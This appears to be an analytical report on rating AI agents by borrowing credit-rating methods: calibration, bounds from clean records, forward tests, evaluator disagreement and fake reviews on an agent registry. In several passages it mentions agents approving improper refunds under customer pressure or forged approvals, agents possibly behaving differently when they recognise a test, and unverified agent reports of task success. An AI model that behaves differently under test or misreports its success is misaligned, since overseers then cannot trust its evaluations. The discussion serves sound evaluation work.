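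Every borrower can default, so a credit rating agency can count defaults by airlines and banks in the same table. AI agents have no common type of failure. A refund agent can pay too much, while a coding agent can delete a database, and a table that added these failures together would be useless to both kinds of buyer. An issuer can define a failure for each kind of work, as the refund claim does, but it then has to build a separate record for each.

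Bond records are also much longer. In S&P Global Ratings' study, the median defaulter failed four years after its first rating. Mnemom introduced its ratings in February 2026, and iAgentFi plans to accept agents with 90 days of operating history. Agents do build up a record faster, though. The shop's refund agent handles 18,000 requests in 90 days, while a typical American corporate bond pays interest twice a year. A rating issuer can learn about common failures within weeks, but it can't learn in 90 days how the agent copes with a Christmas rush or a fraud that nobody has invented yet.

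Companies change slowly enough for old evidence to stay useful. On average, 87% of AAA companies and 75% of B companies still had the same grade a year later. Agents change much faster, and the 18,000 requests that Release 7 handled are only indirect evidence about Release 8. The comparison with bond ratings is weakest on this point, because agents' records are already short and may have to restart several times a year.

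A bond investor's losses are limited to roughly what the borrower owes, but an agent handling a $40 refund could expose the bank details of every customer in the database. For securities backed by pools of loans, Moody's committees multiply the probability of default by the share of the money that investors would then lose. A small expected loss can raise the grade above what default risk alone would justify, but the committees may cap the increase, typically at three to five of the small steps within the scale. An issuer of agent ratings could copy both ideas where losses are in dollars, but would struggle to put a figure on a privacy breach.

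Finally, a default has legal consequences. Lenders can sue, seize collateral or push the company into bankruptcy, so the company tries hard to avoid default, and a default rarely goes unnoticed. Default tables are nearly complete because creditors have strong reasons to report losses. But an overpaid customer has little reason to report the mistake, and an agent issuer can count only the failures it detects.

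An issuer can use the agencies' method of defining an event, counting how often it happens and publishing the results. An issuer that uses letter grades without this method gives buyers the impression that the grades rest on evidence, when that evidence does not yet exist.

### What Mnemom and iAgentFi publish about their grades

| | Mnemom | iAgentFi |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | AAA to CCC in Garden's posts; AAA to D, plus NR, in Glama's listing | AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, D |
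| What defines a grade | A score from 0 to 1,000, with no published cut-offs in either source | A label, from Prime to Distressed |
| Minimum evidence | 10 assessments for a team | 90 days of operation |
| Failure event | None named for the grade | None named for the grade |
| Failure rate by grade | None given | None given |

Neither company gives a failure rate for any grade in these materials. That is unsurprising for iAgentFi, which says on its site that it has not rated any agents. Mnemom already issues grades, but Glama's list of the data returned with each grade has no field for an expected or observed failure rate.

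The two accounts of Mnemom's scale may differ because the company added grades after Garden wrote his posts. Neither account defines D. On S&P's scale, D means the borrower has defaulted. For an agent, it could mean that a serious failure has occurred or only that the score is very low, and buyers would want to treat those cases differently. NR is easier to interpret if it means there is too little evidence for a grade, but buyers should not read it as a good or bad grade. iAgentFi skips CCC and labels D "Distressed", a word bond investors apply to borrowers in trouble who may still pay.

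Mnemom also uses the same letters for different things. A team's score is based 35% on how well its agents' values have fitted together over time and 25% on their individual ratings. Garden wants five badly coordinated AAA agents to score below five well-coordinated A agents. That is a reasonable aim, but an A for a team and an A for a single agent come from different formulas, and nothing published shows that they indicate the same level of risk. Mnemom's tool for scanning websites uses another scale, from A+ to F.

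Moody's adds "(sf)" to its grades for securities backed by pools of loans so that readers do not assume they will behave like company bonds with the same letter. An issuer of agent ratings could similarly mark each grade with the kind of work it covers, such as "A (refunds)".

Software can already act on these letters. Garden gives an example of an automated check that developers can run before releasing code. The check requires a score of at least 700 and a grade of at least A. Mnemom proves cryptographically that it calculated each team's score correctly, but a team with a correctly calculated A could still fail one in ten tasks.

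iAgentFi may eventually have the raw material for a default table. It plans a public database of failures by agents that handle cryptocurrency, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its first ratings are to cover only 20 agents, however, which comes to about three for each grade. Even if all 20 survived a year without a failure, the result would be compatible with an annual failure rate as high as 14%.

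### Calibrating the grades

Calibration is how closely the failure rate implied by a grade matches the rate the issuer later observes. An issuer can test it in five steps. The refund claim is specific enough to illustrate them. All figures in the example are invented.

The issuer first compares the scores of one set of refund agents with their past failures. It might find that agents with scores above 930 paid more than $500 without approval about once in 10,000 requests, and that the rate rose as scores fell. It then sets the grade boundaries so that agents in each grade fail several times as often as those in the grade above. This gives buyers more information than equal bands of 100 points.

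Next, the issuer publishes the expected failure rate for each grade before seeing any new results. It chooses 1 failure per 10,000 requests for A, 5 for BBB and 20 for BB.

The issuer then grades a new set of agents and watches them for the rating period. The agents have to be new because the issuer chose the grade boundaries to fit the earlier data. The issuer also has to keep counting agents that leave, because dropping every agent whose operator withdrew it after a bad month would make the grades look safer than they were. Among companies that S&P Global Ratings had graded B, 44% no longer had a rating after five years. The agency still follows such companies, and its figures for the companies it rated at the start of 2020 include Big Lots, an American retailer that lost its rating well before it defaulted in 2024.

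Suppose the issuer watches ten new agents in each grade, and each handles 18,000 requests. That makes 180,000 requests per grade.

| Grade | Stated rate per 10,000 | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed rate per 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 18 | 31 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| BBB | 5 | 90 | 84 | 4.7 | 3.7 to 5.8 |
| BB | 20 | 360 | 290 | 16.1 | 14.3 to 18.1 |

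The issuer checks whether each grade's stated failure rate lies inside its interval. The BBB agents failed about as often as stated. The BB agents failed less often, so their grade was too harsh. The A agents appear to have failed more often than stated, since even the low end of their interval is above the stated rate.

These intervals assume that failures are spread evenly over the agents in a grade. Suppose instead that one of the ten A agents caused 22 of the 31 failures and the other nine caused one each. The issuer can allow for this by repeatedly drawing ten agents at random from the ten, with repeats, and recalculating the rate each time. The interval for A then runs from about 0.6 to 4.1, which includes the stated rate of 1, so the evidence no longer shows that the whole grade is wrong. One agent probably didn't belong in the grade, and ten agents are too few to calibrate a grade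 when one can make this much difference.

In the last step, the issuer can move a boundary, restate the rate or change the score, but it then has to test the new version on agents it has not used before. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting until the grades fit past results perfectly and learn nothing about the next 90 days. It should also keep the old table public so that buyers can see how often its promises turned out wrong.

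An issuer could also publish both the failure rate per request, as in the table above, and the share of agents in each grade that exceeded their promised rate. The second figure is closer to what bond agencies count, which is the share of companies that default, and it may be useful to a buyer choosing one agent. In the example, 1 in 10 A agents failed more than 12 times as often as their grade implied, but the average of 1.7 doesn't show this.

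Grades can be well calibrated without being very useful. If an issuer gave every agent the same grade and correctly stated the average failure rate, its grades would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them, because the grades wouldn't rank the agents.

### How much a clean record can support

Many agents will have no recorded failures, and operators will want the top grade for them. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with such a record.

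If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record that clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Unless the record is very short, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

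| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A new Mnemom team score is based on ten assessments. Garden describes the team's track record as the share of assessments that rated it low-risk, so ten clean assessments are ten low-risk ratings from Mnemom's own software, not ten completed tasks. Even ten completed tasks with no failures would be compatible with a team that fails on one task in four. Mnemom bases 10% of the team score on how many assessments there are and how recent they are, so a longer record adds points to the score. It should instead narrow the range of failure rates that a buyer has to consider.

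At 200 requests a day, the shop needs 150 days to collect the 30,000 clean requests its claim requires, which is longer than the 90-day rating period. After 90 clean days, the shop can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,000. If the agent fails once, the issuer needs about 47,000 requests in total to support the original claim, or about 63,000 if it fails twice.

This standard also rejects many agents that deserve the grade. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than the claim requires, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 requests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. It is therefore better for issuers to allow a few failures and observe for longer.

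An agent can also have a clean record by luck. If 1,000 agents all fail once in 10,000 requests on average, about 50 of them will still have a clean record after 30,000 requests each. An issuer that gave those 50 an AAA would be rewarding luck, and they would go on to fail as often as the rest.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent, that the agent stays the same, that its future work resembles its past work, and that the issuer detects every failure. Real refund requests can violate all four assumptions.

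Tasks are not independent if many of them are nearly the same. If the 30,000 requests come in groups of ten with almost identical wording, and the agent handles every request in a group alike, the record provides only as much evidence as about 3,000 independent requests. The upper bound rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Fraud makes the dependence worse, because a customer who finds a message that works will send it again and tell others. The agent can then go from no failures to 50 in a single day.

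A change to the agent restarts the count. If the shop rewrites the instructions after 25,000 requests, the current version has a clean record of only 5,000, which supports an upper bound of 0.06%. The earlier requests still provide some evidence if the change was small, but an issuer cannot know that without testing the new version.

An agent's failure rate can depend on the kind of work it does, even when the agent stays the same. Of the 30,000 clean requests at the clothes shop, only about 300 were large enough for the agent to have broken the limit. Those 300 support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for large requests. Half the requests at the furniture shop are large, so the same record is consistent with up to 50 failures per 10,000 requests there.

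If the issuer misses some failures, the bound must be divided by the share it catches. If it catches 80% of failures, 30,000 requests with no detected failure support a bound of 0.0125% instead of 0.01%. If it catches half, the bound is 0.02%. This correction works only when the detector misses failures at random. A detector that cannot detect an order split into two $300 refunds will miss this failure however often it occurs, and more requests will not help.

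An issuer can reduce these problems by counting groups of similar requests instead of single ones, restarting the record with each release, reporting the number of large requests separately, and comparing payments with approvals. If it does none of these, it should not print the 3 ÷ *n* figure next to the grade, because buyers would take it for a guarantee.

### Borrowing evidence from similar agents

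Few agents will handle 30,000 requests before somebody changes them, so issuers will want to combine the records of several agents. Banks do this with borrowers that seldom default. Global Credit Data's *PD and Default Rate Report 2026* (2026) pools the records of more than 50 banks on 70,226 borrowers that are themselves banks, insurers or funds. The default rate is 0.17%, or about 120 defaults. Split evenly, that would be two or three per bank, too few for any bank to learn much from its own records.

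If 100 refund agents each handle 3,000 requests without a failure, their combined record of 300,000 requests supports an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on their average failure rate. The particular agent a buyer hires could still fail much more often. If one of the hundred fails once in 3,000 requests on average, more than 30 times the bound, it still has a 37% chance of handling its 3,000 requests without a failure.

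A compromise is to let each agent's own record pull it gradually away from the group. The issuer treats the group's history as though it were a certain number of earlier requests and adds the agent's own results:

estimated rate = (group failures + agent's failures) ÷ (group requests + agent's requests)

Suppose the issuer decides that the group's history should count as 2 failures in 20,000 requests. An agent with no failures in 3,000 requests then gets an estimate of 0.9 per 10,000, instead of an implausible zero. An agent with 3 failures in 3,000 gets 2.2 per 10,000, although its own failure rate is 10. This lower estimate is a reasonable correction for bad luck if the agents are alike, but if they differ a lot, it makes a bad agent look better by giving it credit for the others' good conduct. The issuer can decide how much weight to give the group's history by measuring how much failure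 rates vary between agents, but it needs enough failures to measure that.

Banks also have a method for estimating default risk in grades where nobody has defaulted. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche devised it in the mid-2000s, when banks using their own risk models had to assign a default probability to every grade. The method assumes the ranking is correct, meaning that a better grade is never riskier than a worse one. To get a cautious figure for the best grade, the bank treats that grade's borrowers as if they were as risky as those in all the lower grades and pools all the borrowers into one sample.

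An issuer with 200 AAA agents, 500 A agents and 300 BBB agents, none of which had a serious failure in a year, could apply it as follows:

| Grade | Agents used for the bound | 95% upper bound per agent per year |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | 300 (BBB only) | 1.0% |
| A | 800 (A and BBB) | 0.37% |
| AAA | 1,000 (all three) | 0.30% |

Without the lower grades, the bound for AAA would be 1.5%, since only 200 agents have that grade. Including the 800 agents with lower grades, none of which failed, reduces the bound to 0.30%, but this is justified only if the AAA agents are at least as safe as those. Banks can defend that assumption with decades of evidence that their rankings work. An agent issuer that has not yet tested its ranking would be assuming what buyers most want it to prove. Pluto and Tasche also provide a version for borrowers that tend to default together, which gives higher bounds.

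### Failures too rare to count

None of these methods can settle how often rare catastrophes happen. Suppose the shop wants assurance that its agent will send $50,000 to a fraudster no more than once in a million requests. It would need 3 million requests without such a payment, which would take 41 years at 200 requests a day. A thousand similar shops could collect that many in 15 days, but the evidence would be weaker. If most of the shops use the same underlying model, a single new trick could defeat them all in the same week, and 15 days without an incident shows little about how often such weeks occur.

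The method of Pluto and Tasche doesn't help much either. It gives a cautious estimate of the failure rate for a grade with no observed failures, but that estimate depends on how many agents were observed and for how long. With 1,000 agent-years, it can't go below about 0.3% a year, however safe the agents are.

Staged tests can fill part of the gap, because they let the issuer estimate separately how often a dangerous request arrives and how often the agent mishandles it. If the tester sends the agent 3,000 forged approvals for very large refunds and it rejects them all, it probably accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000. If such forgeries make up no more than 1 in 10,000 requests in the shop's logs, the combined rate is below about 1 in 10 million. That is a far stronger result than the shop could get by waiting for failures in normal use. But it covers only the forgeries that the tester thought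 of, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. It also leaves out unfamiliar attacks and unlucky combinations of faults, which are the most likely causes of a catastrophe.

To prevent the largest losses, the shop is better off with a payment tool that rejects anything above $500. An engineer can inspect that limit, and it works even if the agent's judgement fails. The issuer can then state that its evidence on large payments comes from the tool, not the agent's record. Where no such limit exists, as with leaked bank details, the issuer should list the event as not rated. Otherwise, a buyer who sees AAA will assume that the grade covers it.

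## Testing ratings against outcomes and against each other

A shop choosing between an A-rated refund agent and a BB-rated one can ask the issuer for the results of four checks besides its calibration table. These test whether the rating's components cover the claim, whether an unchanged agent gets the same rating twice, whether low-rated agents later fail more often than high-rated ones, and whether the rating predicts failures better than facts the shop could look up for free, such as the agent's age, the number of tasks it has handled or the model it runs on.

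### Whether the components cover the claim

The easiest check uses records the issuer already has. The issuer copies an agent's record, adds failures of the kind named in the claim, and recalculates the letter grade. If the grade stays the same even though the altered record clearly violates the claim, the components don't cover the claim. For example, a refund agent might have one scored checkpoint for each of 10,000 requests. Ten improper payments would be ten times the rate that the refund claim allows, but under Mnemom's published weights they would lower the integrity component by only 0.4 points out of 1,000. The compliance component might fall further, depending on its unpublished formula.

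A component's name is a poor guide to what it measures. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains how models respond to HarmBench, a set of such requests used to test models. Assuming several separate tendencies predicted responses held back from the analysis far better than assuming one. Two models with the same HarmBench total may therefore refuse quite different requests, and an issuer that used the total as its "refusal" component would hide the difference.

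According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), safety benchmark designers rarely specify what real-world quantity a score represents, or whether a difference between two scores means a proportional difference in risk. Of the benchmarks it surveyed, 68% relied on isolated, single-turn interactions. A single-turn test would not detect a refund agent that refuses an improper request at first but approves it after the customer's fifth message.

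### Whether the rating repeats

An issuer can test repeatability by scoring the same record twice, which shows how much the judge model's scores vary. Collecting and scoring a second record from the same agent also shows how much the agent's behavior varies.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions, and sorted the results into pass, partial and fail. They excluded runs that failed because of the test equipment. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks received different results across the five runs. An issuer that tested once, as Nag and colleagues did with AgentAudit, could have recorded a different result for those tasks on another run.

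The researchers, who work for the company Centific, also checked whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the recorded pass, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, and whether its report of success was true. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all of these checks and stayed stable. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and instability was the main reason the others failed. The paper is a preprint, and Centific has not yet released the code, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

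Sediqin and colleagues use a ratio that an issuer could apply to its own scores:

share of variation that is signal = variance between agents ÷ (variance between agents + variance between repeats)

If agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and repeated measurements of one agent have a standard deviation of 10, true differences account for 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, of the variance in scores. If the agents in a marketplace are more alike, with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same measurement noise reduces that share to 20%, and most of the difference between two agents' scores would be luck.

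An issuer that works from production logs can't ask customers to repeat their requests, but it can randomly split one period's requests into two halves and rate each half as if it came from a separate agent. If the halves often get different letter grades, the scale has more grades than the evidence supports.

A rating must be repeatable, but a worthless rating can be repeatable too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports agreement of 0.74 between repeated runs of the same judge model, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Agreement with human graders was only 0.42 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for GPT-5.4.

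The rating service AgentRisk discloses a clearer case of its own in *Nearly 1 million agents got the same score*. Its first scoring engine had no data for 98% of the individual measurements and gave each of those a default of 2.5. To make the agents look less alike, the engine then adjusted their scores using a hash of each agent's ID. The hash never changes, so the resulting differences would have passed any repeatability test even though they were meaningless. Even with the adjustments, 84.6% of 974,000 agents scored between 2.0 and 2.9. AgentRisk announced a new engine that leaves missing data out.

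### Running a forward test

In a forward test, an issuer finds out whether ratings issued on one date predict what happens afterwards. Banks have to do something similar with the models they use to rate borrowers. CBUAE's *Rating Models*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires them to define default explicitly, archive every rating with its date, test models on a separate sample and have someone independent validate the results. An issuer of agent ratings could proceed as follows:

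1. Save every agent's grade, score and version on one date, and give an outsider a copy so that nobody can revise it later.
2. Write down what counts as an incident, how long the test will run and who will decide doubtful cases. The people who decide should not see the ratings.
3. Follow every agent on the list to the end of the period, including those whose operators withdraw them or whose ratings lapse.
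4. Measure how well the saved ratings separated the agents that had incidents from those that didn't, and publish the result even if it is embarrassing.

The usual measure for the last step is the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, the issuer takes each possible cut-off on the rating scale and supposes that a buyer rejects every agent rated below it. The issuer then plots the share of failed agents the buyer would have rejected against the share of good agents the buyer would have rejected. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen agent that failed had a lower rating than a randomly chosen agent that didn't, with ties counting as half. A rating no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

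Suppose an issuer follows 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated agents, and records whether each has at least one incident:

| Rating | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Low | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Pairing each of the 10 agents that failed with each of the 190 that didn't gives 1,900 pairs. The failed agent had the lower rating in 784 pairs (8 × 98) and the higher rating in 184 (2 × 92). The other 932 pairs were ties, which count as half, so the area is (784 + 466) ÷ 1,900, or about 0.66. Banks often report the accuracy ratio instead, which is twice the area minus one, here 0.32.

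The area falls short of 1.0 partly because there are only two grades. Even if all ten failures had been in the low-rated group, the area would be only 0.76, because 90 agents that did not fail would share the low grade with them.

The low-rated agents failed four times as often, but with only ten failures, chance could produce a split like this fairly easily. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the ten failures had nothing to do with the ratings. That probability is about 10% (a two-sided p of 0.10), close to the chance of getting at least eight heads or at least eight tails in ten coin tosses. Researchers conventionally want less than 5%. With twice as many agents and the same failure rates, there would be 4 and 16 failures, the area would stay at 0.66, and p would fall to about 0.01.

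A single incident can also change the result of a small test. If a reviewer decided that one of the two incidents among high-rated agents didn't count, p would drop to about 0.035 and the issuer could announce a significant result. If someone found a third, p would rise to about 0.21. The issuer therefore has to define what counts as an incident before the test.

### When low-rated agents get only safe work

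Ratings influence which agents get which tasks, and this can make a comparison of ratings with outcomes misleading. Suppose a marketplace sends most large refund requests to high-rated agents. A high-rated agent wrongly pays 0.1% of requests above $500, and a low-rated one wrongly pays ten times as many, or 1%, so the ratings rank the two correctly.

Each agent then handles 10,000 requests. Half of the high-rated agent's requests are large, and it makes an average of 5 wrongful payments. Only 1 in 100 of the low-rated agent's requests is large, and it makes an average of 1 wrongful payment. Counting incidents per agent, or even per request, would make the low-rated agents look safer.

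Counting wrongful payments per large request corrects this example, but the comparison is impossible if the marketplace gives low-rated agents no large requests. In that case, the issuer could test grades that it has saved but not yet shown to anyone, so that buyers cannot act on them. Or the marketplace could assign a small share of large requests at random and have a manager check each payment before the money leaves. If the issuer has defined failures as attempted wrongful payments, the ones the manager stops still count.

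The opposite error is also possible. Shops tend to watch low-rated agents more closely, so they find more of those agents' mistakes. A rating could then appear to predict failures when it mostly predicts how closely agents are inspected. To avoid this, the issuer should check high-rated and low-rated agents equally closely, for instance by matching every payment against its approval.

### Whether simpler facts would do as well

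If the 100 high-rated agents in the example were exactly the ones running on a newer model, the model's name would give the same area of 0.66. The buyer could learn the name without paying for a rating.

An issuer can test for this by predicting incidents first from simple facts (age, task volume, base model) and then from those facts plus the rating, and checking both sets of predictions on agents it didn't use to build them. The difference in area between the two sets is what the rating adds. Ten incidents are far too few. By the rule of thumb of ten failures per predictor, a test with three facts and a rating needs about 40 agents that failed, or 800 agents in all if 5% fail.

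Simple facts may predict less than they seem to. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied 65,175 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. A skill gives an agent written instructions, sometimes with code, for using tools. The researchers recorded seven features of each skill on 22 June 2026, including downloads, stars and number of versions, and checked on 14 July which skills were still listed.

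None of the seven features predicted the outcome consistently across all their checks. When they limited the analysis to skills created by 20 March, before much of the registry's growth, the relationship with downloads reversed. Remaining in a registry for three weeks is not the same as behaving well, since an author may remove a safe skill. But the design is close to a forward test, and the reversal is a good reason to repeat such tests when the mix of agents changes.

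AgentRisk used a weaker check on its own signals. It kept the length of an agent's biography, whether the agent's record lists any source sites, and the agent's platform because these varied enough to spread the scores out. A signal can do that without being related to trustworthiness, and AgentRisk's account gives no evidence that agents with longer biographies have fewer incidents.

### What ESG ratings show about disagreement

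Buyers can compare raters with each other even before anyone has data on outcomes. Investors have done this for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six prominent raters on 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They give a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) cites a 2018 newspaper comparison that found a similar gap, with one ESG rating explaining 13% of the variation in another, compared with nearly 82% for credit ratings.

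To find out why the ratings disagreed, Berg and his co-authors sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. They then recalculated each pair of ratings with identical weights on the categories both raters covered, so any remaining difference had to come from measurement. The refund agent examples below are hypothetical.

| Source of disagreement | Share for ESG ratings | What it could look like for a refund agent |
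|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater matches payments with approvals, and another asks a judge model about the agent's reasoning |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes leaked bank details, and another leaves them out |
| Weight | 6% | Both include drift, but give it different weights |

With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. If agent ratings follow the same pattern, raters who adopted the same weights would still disagree almost as much. They would reduce their disagreement more by agreeing on what counts as an improper refund and how to detect one.

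Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in others, and this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest this may happen because analysts specialise in companies and carry a general impression from one category to the next. A judge model that scores all of an agent's components from the same transcript could have the same problem, so an issuer might use a separate judge for each component.

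The researchers attribute much of the agreement between credit raters to a clearer target, the probability of default, and to accounting standards that matured over a century. Agent raters have neither. Raters can also agree because they share data, so two agent raters who rely on the same bad log will agree. The KLD and MSCI ratings came from the same company and probably used much the same data, and measurement accounted for only 17% of the difference between them.

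### Scanners that disagree about the same skill

For AI agents, the closest comparisons cover the skills that agents install. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Only 468 skills, or 0.69%, had flags from all three scanners. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern with five scanners and 27,111 skills from another registry, where 8,402 skills had a flag from at least one scanner and 33 had flags from all five.

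Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. If so, the scanners disagree about scope, in Berg's terms. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged only suspicious. The explanation is plausible, but the registry's automated verdict uses the scanners' results as inputs, so it isn't independent evidence of which scanner was right.

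Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners with human judgement. Two annotators with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills the annotators thought deserved a flag, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could reconstruct, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry. The labels also reflect human judgement of the skills' text, so the study doesn't show how well the scanners identify skills that caused harm.

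A buyer cannot make such scores reliable by taking a vote. If the registry acted only when at least two of its three scanners flagged a skill, it would ignore more than four-fifths of the flagged skills that Koc and colleagues found. Acting on every flag would mean treating many harmless skills as dangerous. When raters look for different things, the buyer needs to see each rater's findings separately rather than an average.

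### RiskRubric's move to several evaluators

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, is moving its RiskRubric rating system from one evaluator to several. RiskRubric launched in September 2025 with a single scanner, which gave AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, explains that relying on one scanner provides only one viewpoint and creates a single point of failure. In version 2, Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk will run their own scanners under a common methodology.

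Each scanner must keep its raw test results for audit, disclose when it is scoring its own operator's products, and produce stable scores on repeated runs "within reasonable bounds". Catteddu gives no figure for those bounds. He does not list any requirement that scanners agree with each other or show that low-scoring systems later have more incidents.

Version 2 also adds a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed to a score. More scanners can check more things, but their number doesn't show how closely they agree. A buyer would have less reason to trust a rating from three scanners that gave an agent 30, 60 and 90 than one from two scanners that gave it 60 and 62. Publishing the spread of scores next to the count would show this difference.

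The evaluators' independence is also limited. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for version 2. A common methodology makes the scores easier to compare, but all three scanners could miss a failure that its designers didn't think of.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on the impact of an attack, its likelihood and how often it succeeded in tests. Anyone with incident records could check the likelihoods. Catteddu considers the first version's grades useful for procurement, but he reports no test of them against outcomes.

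It is also unclear when agents will get these scores. Catteddu includes agents in version 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), published the same day, mentions only models and MCP servers, the services that connect agents to outside tools. Both give the third quarter of 2026 as the launch date, but a web search found no report that version 2 had launched.

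### No published forward test

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers since June 2025, found no forward test of any agent rating. The searches did not cover news or issuers' own websites, so a company may have posted one there. Benchmark evidence gives little reason to assume that a rating would pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict a system's real-world behavior. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

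An outsider could start a forward test of Mnemom's ratings now by saving the grades, which are public by default. Finding out which agents later failed would be much harder, because operators hold the payment and approval records.

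## Making the rating hard to manipulate

Once buyers rely on a rating, a better grade brings an operator more work, so some operators will try to raise their grade without improving the agent. They can write fake reviews, behave well on small jobs until somebody trusts them with a large one, replace an identity that has a poor record with a new one, or tune the agent to the published scoring rules. An issuer can make all of these tactics harder, but each defence also burdens honest operators.

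### Fake reviews on ERC-8004

One party can run many false identities, known as Sybil identities, and have each of them praise the same agent. iAgentFi plans to use reviews from ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for agents. Those reviews are public, so researchers can check how many look genuine. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 reviews.

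The registry bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but it identifies owners only by address, and anyone can open more addresses. To find reviewer accounts that might belong to the same party, the researchers traced which account first sent money to each one. They flagged those with a common source, then recalculated the agents' scores without their reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
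|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged reviews on score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The effect on scores was measured only for agents that also had unflagged reviews. On Ethereum, flagged reviews had raised those agents' scores by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents that offered a service and had a valid registration. Whoever wrote the reviews seems to have favoured agents that a buyer might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviews had lowered scores. The largest group of reviewers there had 20 members and posted 21,863 reviews, 73% of which gave a score of 70. That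 pattern looks more like automated scoring than an attack on rivals.

Accounts that got their first money from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner. An exchange may send first funds to thousands of unrelated customers, often from ordinary accounts. The method can also miss groups of accounts that do share an owner, because it leaves out reviewers whose first money came from a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). The researchers traced one such contract to its operator and found 80 accounts that had each given ten agents a perfect score. 79 of them then made no further transactions. The flagged percentages are therefore estimates of suspicious activity, though patterns like this one are hard to explain as independent opinion.

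A fake review costs very little compared with what it can achieve. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more top score to reach 90 out of 100. On Base, agents with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a review. Little money was at stake for most of these agents, however, and the study did not examine whether any buyer lost money because of a manipulated score.

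They recommend that the registry fix a scale for each kind of score, limit each reviewer's influence on the rating, and replace the average with a median. One reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times, so a limit would help. A median resists a minority of extreme scores, but where more than 90% of reviews are suspect, the suspect reviewers determine the median.

The researchers also want each review to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had no such evidence. The registry doesn't check the evidence reviewers supply, and on Base the method flagged 92.6% of reviews with a claimed payment proof, the same share as for reviews without any evidence. Requiring verified payments would be better, but it would exclude customers of free services, and a determined manipulator could still pay itself.

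An issuer such as iAgentFi that filters out suspect reviews would have no reviews left for most rated agents on Base. For those agents, it should mark that part of the rating as missing instead of falling back on the unfiltered score.

### Ratings from a buyer's own payments

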